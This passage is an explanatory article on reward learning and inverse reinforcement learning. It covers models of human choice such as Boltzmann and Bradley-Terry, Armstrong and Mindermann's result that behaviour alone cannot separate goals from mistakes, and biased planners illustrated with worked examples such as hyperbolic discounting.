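# Models of human choice in reward learning, and whether AI alignment is partly a cognitive science problem

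## What reward learning infers and why it needs a model of the chooser

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from what that person does. The evidence can be a driver's steering, a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, or a person's push to move a robot's arm away from a vase. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers use this method when they cannot write such a rule by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. Most drivers can demonstrate how they trade speed against comfort and distance from the next car, but hardly anyone could write down how much each is worth relative to the others.

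The data used in reward learning record a person's behaviour, which depends on what the person wants but also on how they forget, hurry and guess. Any method that infers wants from behaviour has to assume a rule for how wants turn into behaviour. This rule is called the human model, or in some papers the planner or the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete human model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most working methods use a one-line formula instead. Because of this gap, some researchers regard AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as partly a problem for cognitive science.

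### States, actions and discounting

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. A state records everything that matters at one moment, an action is something the person can do in that state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate this with golf. The state holds the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke gives a reward of −1. A policy specifies, for each state, the action the player takes or the probability of each action she might take.

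Because rewards arrive over time, the formalism also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

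### Bayes' rule and its middle term

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person's actions as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to reward functions:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before anyone watched the person. The left side is how plausible it is afterwards. The middle term, which the human model supplies, is the probability that someone with that reward function would behave this way. If every reward function made the behaviour equally likely, observing it would not change how plausible any of them was.

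The same choice can support different conclusions about a rater's preferences, depending on how we model her choices. Suppose she likes answer A either one unit more or one unit less than answer B, with equal prior probability, and she picks A. If we model her as choosing the answer she prefers 73% of the time, the probability that she prefers A rises from 50% to 73%. If we model her as 99% reliable, it rises to 99%, and if we model her as picking at random, it stays at 50%. If we model her as usually picking the answer she likes less, her choice is evidence that she prefers B. Even a million clicks of the same kind would not show which of these models is right.

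Methods that avoid explicit probabilities still contain a model of the human. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is a model of people who never err. Their algorithm returns the most probable reward function under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, as Ramachandran and Amir proved, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior gives most states a reward near zero.

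### The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas

The usual way to allow for error is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses better options. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. Ramachandran and Amir interpret their version of the parameter as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's skill.

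With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, where r is the reward of each:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

Take a rater who prefers A to B 73% of the time. Her odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the reward gap must equal 1. If β is 1, the gap is 1. If β is 2, the gap is 0.5. The percentages fix only the product. A ranks above B either way, but suppose A costs 0.7 units more to produce: the extra cost is worth paying under the first reading and not under the second. (Nor need β be the same for every rater, or for one rater on every question.)

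Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option formula in 1952, in a statistics paper about ranking items from paired comparisons. The psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at the many-option form in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), and the economist Daniel McFadden brought it into econometrics in 1973. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Boltzmann model obeys Luce's choice axiom, so the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This makes calculation easier, but it is not always true of people. If a rater is indifferent between A and B, and someone adds a near-copy of B, the formula gives each of the three a third of the choices, though many people would still choose A half the time.

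### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from observed sequences of actions. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, and credit Ng and Russell with the first version for Markov decision processes, in 2000. The probabilistic methods that followed introduced the Boltzmann formula to IRL. Ramachandran and Amir tested their probabilistic method on randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect simulated demonstrators, one that had not finished learning the best policy and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their method came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Allowing for error evidently helps, though these demonstrators were programs whose errors were probably milder than people's.

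In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, under which the modeller assumes no more regularity than the observed behaviour requires. In a later variant, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Skalse and Abate justify this variant with the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster plan fails badly after one mistake. They count this variant, the Boltzmann model and perfect optimality as the three standard human models in IRL.

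### The same inversion in people's heads

Cognitive scientists also use Bayes' rule for goals as a theory of how people understand one another. Baker and colleagues showed members of the MIT subject pool short animations of "aliens" crossing a simple maze towards goals marked with letters. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers computed the same probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to a model in which an alien picks efficient moves with Boltzmann noise.

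They compared a crude rule that uses only the latest move with three versions of the theory, which differ in the kind of goal an alien can have. In the second experiment, people judged the alien's goal at an earlier point on a finished path. In the third, people judged which route the same alien would take from a new starting place. The figures are correlations with people's judgements.

| Assumption about the alien | Goal during the walk (16 people) | Goal in retrospect (16 people) | Route from a new start (23 people) |
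|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule does nearly as well in the first experiment because most walks clearly lead toward one letter. It fails when the latest moves are ambiguous but the earlier path indicates the goal. For example, when an alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants doubted that it was heading for the goal it could have reached through the gap, but the crude rule rated both goals about equally likely. Predictions from a new starting place distinguish the theories much more clearly.

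The best-fitting values of β matter more for reward learning than the high correlations do. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal version with β at 2. The fixed-goal version could account for a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a lower β, which makes the alien's choices noisier. A human model with too few kinds of goal will treat purposeful behaviour as error.

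Liu and Spelke (2016) review evidence that by the age of five children assume that other people plan for the most reward at the least cost, and Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to social goals. All of this work concerns how observers interpret behaviour, and people may well read each other as noisy optimisers without being noisy optimisers themselves. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, everyone could also see everything, so no alien acted on a false belief. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that cognitive scientists explain how people infer things quickly from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, whereas engineers often analyse large sets of expert demonstrations.

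### Bradley-Terry in the training of chatbots

The most widely used form of reward learning today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew up, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in domains where a reward function is hard to design. His own example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish: neither is correct, and a reader can still prefer one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) sets out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. They fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. (The weight on that penalty also goes by the letter β. It has nothing to do with how reliably raters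 choose.)

The reward model is usually a language model too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model until the win probabilities implied by its scores match how often people preferred one answer to the other. This method is still standard in 2026, although *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels now often come from a prompted language model, either alongside human annotators or in place of them.

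The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The usual training formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater and every question. Each comparison's effect on the reward model is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. A choice it had rated 5% likely therefore has 19 times the effect of one it had rated 95% likely, so a rater's mistake on an easy question can change the model more than her sound answer to the next. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the formula assumes transitive preferences (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C), and that real preferences violate this. Lambert observes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL, although the two are closely related. This may be why RLHF researchers tend to treat the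 Bradley-Terry formula as just a training loss, although it is also a claim about how people choose.

### Why not simply copy the person?

A program can copy a person without a model of how people choose, by learning to do in each state whatever the person did there. The McGill slides cite two cases where this worked, a self-driving vehicle from 1989 and a flight simulator from 1992. But the program also copies the person's errors. If someone takes a wrong turn on one walk home in five, so will the program. A reward learner with a suitable model of human choice can treat the wrong turns as noise, infer that the person wants to get home, and take the right turn every time.

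The other reason to infer a reward function, rather than copy behavior, is that it can apply in new situations. If the usual street is closed, a program that copies a driver's route has no example to follow, while a program that knows the destination can plan another route. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task for this reason, though Skalse and Abate find that the standard human models cannot guarantee such transfer. Some uses of IRL don't need the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng showed that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. That is enough for driving. But to do better than a person by that person's own standard, a system has to treat some of what the person did as a mistake, and it needs the human model to identify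 which part.

Random noise around the best choice is a thin account of mistakes. A fuller human model may have to represent:

- What the person believes. Someone who walks to a closed café was probably wrong about the opening hours, and a model with no place for beliefs would have to find some other reason for the trip.
- How the person weighs the present against the future. Most IRL work assumes a constant discount per step, while a large body of behavioural research, which Skalse and Abate cite, favours hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.
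- How far ahead the person plans. A beginner at chess who loses her queen in four moves did not want to lose it.
- What the person attends to. Ho and Griffiths describe an eye-tracking task in which people choosing among three snacks looked longer at the ones they valued more, so they did not examine the options equally before they chose.
- How a judgement becomes a report. Lambert notes that the visual display of the options can influence what people prefer, and that preferences can shift over a long run of labels.

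## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

A model of human choice that includes false beliefs, impatience and inattention is more realistic than one that adds random noise around the best choice, but it also allows several explanations for almost anything a person does. Someone who never goes to the dentist may not care about her teeth, or she may care and keep putting it off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's wants from her mistakes without some further assumption, and argued that a preference for simple explanations is not enough.

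### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The human model p, which they call the planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and lapses. The pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. This means that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what she does.

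In the easiest case for the observer, he knows how the world responds to every action and what the agent would do in every possible state. He only has to split π into p and R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Perfect knowledge of her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Some compatible pairs are so crude that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

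- The indifferent planner with zero reward. She wants nothing, and her planner returns π regardless.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does. This planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to every other action.
- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. This planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to the rest.

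Suppose she works on the fourth floor and rides the lift every morning, although an open staircase starts right beside it. The degenerate pairs then correspond to these readings:

| Reading | Reward for lift | Reward for stairs | Planner | Prediction for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the easy ride | 1 | 0 | Picks what she wants most | Lift |
| She doesn't care and follows a routine | 0 | 0 | Ignores her wants | Lift |
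| She would rather climb and always gives in | −1 | 0 | Picks what she wants least | Lift |

The predictions are identical, but the right way to help her depends on what she wants. A building system should have the lift waiting when she arrives if she wants the easy ride, but send it elsewhere if she would rather climb.

Watching her on more mornings would not show which pair is right. Suppose she takes the stairs because the lift has broken down, or for a week after a doctor frightens her. On those days, the greedy pair's reward function gives 1 to taking the stairs and the anti-greedy pair's gives −1. Both pairs still fit her behaviour, because their reward functions are built from her policy, which already includes what she does after a breakdown or a doctor's warning.

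An engineer cannot avoid the problem by giving up on finding R and looking for a policy that turns out tolerably whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. Define regret as the total reward that the best policy would earn minus what the chosen policy earns. For any policy the system follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

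A person's behaviour is compatible with both a reward function R and its opposite, −R, so a system that learns only from that behaviour cannot rule out high regret. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst policies, and that the best earns 10 and the worst −10. A system whose policy earns 4 has a regret of 6 under R. Under −R, the same policy earns −4 while the best earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. This is a worst-case bound, and a system could easily do better by luck, but the person's behaviour would not show whether it had.

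### Why the simplest explanation may be a degenerate one

Scientists routinely face this kind of gap. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, and scientists follow Occam's razor by picking a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy. Given a program for π, the indifferent planner needs one more instruction (ignore the input and return π), and the greedy pair needs a short loop that finds the largest reward. If the shortest program for everything the woman would ever do were a billion characters long, the degenerate pairs might add a few hundred.

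The sign of the reward is just as hard to recover. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given any reward R, acts as p would given −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Suppose an engineer did find a fair account of the woman, in which she values her health and gives too little weight to next year. Reversing both her wants and how she responds to them gives a second account that predicts the same behaviour and is nearly the same length. Which account is shorter may depend on whether the programming language writes rewards as gains or as costs. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of twenty bits makes odds of a million to one. The prior could therefore strongly favour one account for a reason that has nothing to do with her.

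All of this depends on the language used to measure complexity. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for it and every other pair has a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs and flip the signs add no more than a small constant c to the complexity. The complexity of the degenerate pairs is then within c of that of the simplest compatible pair. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

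A simplicity rule would prefer a degenerate pair to a sensible account of the woman only if the sensible account is longer, which is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. A sensible account has to specify how large every bias is in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant information shifts a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair needs no such detail, because she never errs under the greedy pair and always errs under the anti-greedy pair.

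A complicated account can still be the shortest one available, though. If brains contain something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may well include both, much as the shortest account of the planets' future positions uses the law of gravity. The conjecture therefore remains open, but so does the problem with signs. A physicist uses the law and the planets' starting positions together, so if errors in the two cancel, the predictions are still correct. A reward learner discards the planner and maximises the reward function alone, so an error in the planner can no longer cancel one in the reward function.

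Counting running time as well as program length makes little difference. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy, and the other two can match that speed if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a plainer version of the argument. In his introduction to it, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every way of favouring simple models in machine learning, though he still finds it suggestive.

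### The older ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

IRL researchers knew from the start that behaviour does not single out one reward function, even for a person who never makes mistakes. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them does not change the order of her preferences.

A less trivial case is shaping, in which someone adds rewards that cancel along every route. For example, a driver loses 9 points when she enters a street and gains 10 when she leaves it one step later. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the later 10 points are worth 9 when she enters, so no route becomes more or less attractive. In general, one can add Φ(s) − γ × (the expected Φ of the next state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that if people choose by a Boltzmann-type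 rule, and the transition rule and discount factor are fixed, behaviour identifies the reward up to this shaping term and no further, however rich the data.

New environments reduce this ambiguity. If the city changes its road layout, the added charges and refunds no longer cancel, and two reward functions that used to predict the same route can now predict different ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), who showed that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments removes the ambiguity. This result assumes that the behaviour is optimal. If the planner is unknown too, each new road layout reveals more of the policy, but every degenerate pair can be extended to fit it.

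### Unlimited data, and data with the wrong model

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a similar worry without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he thinks this problem is wide open.

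Christiano argues that a more accurate model is always better if the goal is to predict people or match an expert. A system meant to outdo the expert also needs a model of the expert's mistakes, and predictive accuracy cannot show whether that model is right. He also doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company. He thinks progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but is much more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

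Real systems have limited data and must assume something about the planner. Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. The method can then settle on a single reward function that is wrong, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem, where too many reward functions fit the behaviour.

People make some mistakes because they have false beliefs, such as walking to a café they don't know is closed. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about her preferences.

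Long-term plans cause a subtler failure. Suppose a man spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which he enjoys the task for its own sake predicts his actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error about how the task leads to the goal can lower its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects for accuracy will then choose the model without the goal. That model fails badly when conditions change. If the man is offered a shortcut to the goal, it predicts that he will carry on with the task. Such mistakes are likely because the available records are often incomplete. For example, a website may record a student's evenings of reading but not the exam the student was preparing for.

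Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does so on the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that allows only random noise around optimal choice gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it, the model's estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she did not care.

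Better prediction would fix Alice's case, but Steinhardt and Evans think it would not fix Bob's. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a huge range of imagined circumstances. Many people would still say that he is addicted and does not value smoking, because of what they know about addiction, which is not contained in any record of when he smokes.

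### What restrictions on the planner buy

The theorems count any function from reward functions to policies as a planner, including ones that no brain could plausibly carry out. One reader objected to Armstrong that a single ordinary act rules out the absurd planners. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is hard to reconcile with a planner that always does what he wants least. Armstrong replied that any one reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. An engineer who excluded them all would have written the right reward function by hand in the process.

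The woman at the lift shows why both are partly right. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-greedy planner. But we still can't tell whether she likes comfort and plans well, or wants to be fit and is weak-willed on weekday mornings, because in either case she gets most of what she wants over a lifetime. Unresolved disagreements about what people want are usually between explanations like these two.

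The Boltzmann model makes IRL possible because it severely restricts how choices can depend on rewards. One-off choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap between the options. If β could be negative, the same data would fit equally well a person who had the opposite preferences and tended to choose the option they liked less. Engineers take β to be positive, usually without saying so, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

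A looser restriction can fail in practice. In an interview with Filan, Shah described training a neural network on the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds to learn both the planner and the rewards. When he assumed only that the planner was the same in every world, maximising the learned rewards earned about zero true reward on average, the same as maximising a random reward function. He had to add an assumption, such as near-optimal choice, to get useful results.

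A comment quoted in *reward learning summary* proposes, as a more general restriction, treating a planner as more probable the more reward it would earn, on average, across randomly chosen reward functions. An indifferent planner would score poorly because it ignores the reward function it is given, and the anti-greedy planner would score worse. But a planner that never errs would score highest, and it still fits the woman's behaviour perfectly when paired with a reward function that rewards whatever she does. Making this explanation less probable would require a penalty on elaborate reward functions, and the weight of that penalty would then determine how many of her actions count as mistakes.

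Psychology can supply much narrower restrictions, such as measured discount curves, limits on memory, and resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. These are very useful, but the experiments behind them already rely on assumptions about what the participants wanted. To call the effect of social security numbers a bias, a psychologist has to assume that nobody wants to pay more for chocolate because their number ends in 90. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but the payments alone would not establish it.

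Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. These premises concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot learn them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. They still hope that, given a few minimal assumptions, we could learn the rest from data.

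### Speech, regret and brain data

If we ask the woman and she says she wishes she took the stairs, that is evidence of what she wants only if people mostly mean what they say. Her answers can't establish this, because a full policy covers what she says as well as where she walks, and Christiano's lookup table already contains her answer to every question. A planner that makes her misreport her wants fits this policy as well as one that makes her report them honestly. Rough honesty is a small assumption that helps a lot. It is harder to decide how far to trust a given answer, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

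Regret concerns the choice itself, which seems to make it more informative, but it does not reliably identify mistakes. People regret good decisions that turned out badly, such as declining a foolish bet that would have paid off, and fail to regret bad decisions they never think about again. An observer therefore needs a rule for which regrets to believe, and that rule is another part of the human model.

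Brain data can provide information that behaviour cannot, because two mechanisms can produce the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want the money, and be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and be running a program that estimates the chance from his manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who read the code could tell which program she was running, but only if they knew that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really stands for that, and neurons have no labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that turns a snapshot of the brain into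 beliefs, preferences and biases.

One candidate for a person's reward function is the reward signal from which the brain learns. Butlin gives two reasons for doubt in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. People seem to use several systems for learning values, which may not share a reward function, and the whole framework of learning from reward may describe human choice poorly. Even if researchers could identify a single innate reward function, it would leave out much of what people value, since it probably covers food and injury but not books and particular friendships, which people learn to value. A brain scan could not show whether an AI system should serve the innate signal or the learned values.

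People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to computers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. People may not share all of these assumptions. In a 1984 study that the paper cites, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

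## False beliefs, impatience and distorted values written into the human model

A researcher who assumes something about how people err still has to turn that assumption into a formula that gives the probability of each action. "People are impatient" doesn't do this on its own. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) formalize biases systematically by starting with the equation for an ideal planner and changing one part of it at a time.

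This is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

For each action, the planner considers every state s′ that might come next. Each state is worth the reward for reaching it plus the discounted value of being there. The planner averages these amounts, weighting each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

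| Part of the equation | Bias | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Random error | A Boltzmann-weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled so that they sum to 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × the value of that outcome), then rescaled |
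| Reward | Loss aversion | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of r as −c log(1 + r) |
| Sum over time | Judging an experience by its peak | The person values the highest reward along the way more than the total |
| Discount | Short-sightedness | A smaller γ, a limit on the number of steps planned, or hyperbolic discounting |

A parameter sets the strength of each bias. If an action works 80% of the time, someone with n = 2 plans as though it worked 94% of the time. If two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth one unit more, an optimist with ω = 1 assigns the better one a probability of 73%. The optimist's beliefs depend on what she wants, so a learner cannot estimate one without the other.

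The change to the reward comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, a loss weighs more than an equal gain, and each extra dollar matters less as the sum grows. With c at 2, a gain of 20 counts as 3.0 and a loss of 10 as −4.8, so a person would turn down a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10, even though it earns 5 on average. A learner that took her choice at face value would conclude that losing 10 is worse for her than gaining 20 is good. The formula leaves out the theory's claim that people give too much weight to small probabilities. Modelling that would also require changing the transition probabilities.

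### Impatience that depends on the delay

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how impatient the person is, instead of by a constant γ for each day of waiting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example with k = 1. A woman who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110 ÷ 2 = 55, and takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, she compares 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 with 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44, and prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

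She reverses because the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first takes off only about 3%. A constant discount would take off the same fraction both times. (Setting k to 1 makes for easy arithmetic and a very impatient person, who would swap $110 in a month for $3.50 today.)

A one-line change to the Bellman equation can't reproduce the reversal. Chan and colleagues use a formula in which each step of waiting turns a value V into V ÷ (1 + kV). The value of a single reward then falls along a hyperbola, but adding the same wait to two options never changes which is worth more, so their simulated person would never change her mind about the $110. A model that reproduces the reversal has to track how far away each reward is and specify what the person expects her later self to do.

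Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show why those expectations matter. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to the woman before she buys, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has paid, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and she would rather go home.

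What she does depends on how she plans. A resolute planner sticks to the plan she made at the desk, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner buys it because she expects to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward function and discount curve. Skalse and Abate cite a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that only constant discounting always avoids such conflicts. The usual human models in IRL use constant discounting, so they don't need to distinguish these planners.

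### The doughnut shop and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues built a learner that can distinguish naive from sophisticated planners. Their simulated people walk around a small map with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids this shop, and she reaches the cafe.

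A simplified map with one doughnut shop shows how hyperbolic discounting produces both walks. The cafe is worth 20 and the doughnuts 9, with k at 1. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the cafe is two steps beyond it. At the start, the cafe is worth 20 ÷ 6 = 3.3 and the doughnuts 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, so Alice sets off for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 9 and the cafe 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7, so she goes in. Beth knows that she would go in too, so the short route is worth only 2.25 to her. A seven-step detour to the cafe is worth 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5, so she takes it.

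In the formal model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Alice assumes that her later self will discount each reward by its delay from today. Beth correctly predicts that her later self will measure delays from the time of each new choice. Both choose with some Boltzmann noise.

The learner infers what kind of person it is observing by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of five unknowns: how much the person values each place, what she believes about which places are open, whether she discounts and how she plans, how steep her discounting is, and how noisy her choices are. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so doughnuts can be very tempting up close even if they aren't the best meal overall.

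The learner concludes from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing this, and then settled for the cafe.

In a further test, one person makes three trips, eating doughnuts on two of them and going to the cafe on the other. A learner that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, despite the two doughnut trips, because on the cafe trip she took Beth's detour, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes doughnuts more. But 0.59 is only slightly above even, and it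 rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely, so the conclusion depends partly on an assumption about noise that three trips are too few to test.

Evans and colleagues then gave human judges the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, people who hadn't seen those earlier visits wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The learner's three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route were the same as the judges'. Both ranked a false belief or a simple preference as more likely than time inconsistency, which explains these routes only if the two meals have fairly similar values.

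In the third experiment, which used the three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the cafe. The paper gives a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual calculation for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, an even split would suggest that many people consider more than which meal the person chose most often.

All three experiments compare the learner with human observers, who could make the same mistakes about the walker as the learner. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard of comparison as a priority for further work. Still, agreement with human judges is useful evidence that the learner has some of the shared assumptions about other people that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, nobody could learn from behaviour alone.

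### Helping an impatient person be patient

An assistant might try to learn an impatient person's reward function and then plan for her without the impatience. Skalse and Abate prove that this can fail even if the human model is exactly right and the data are unlimited.

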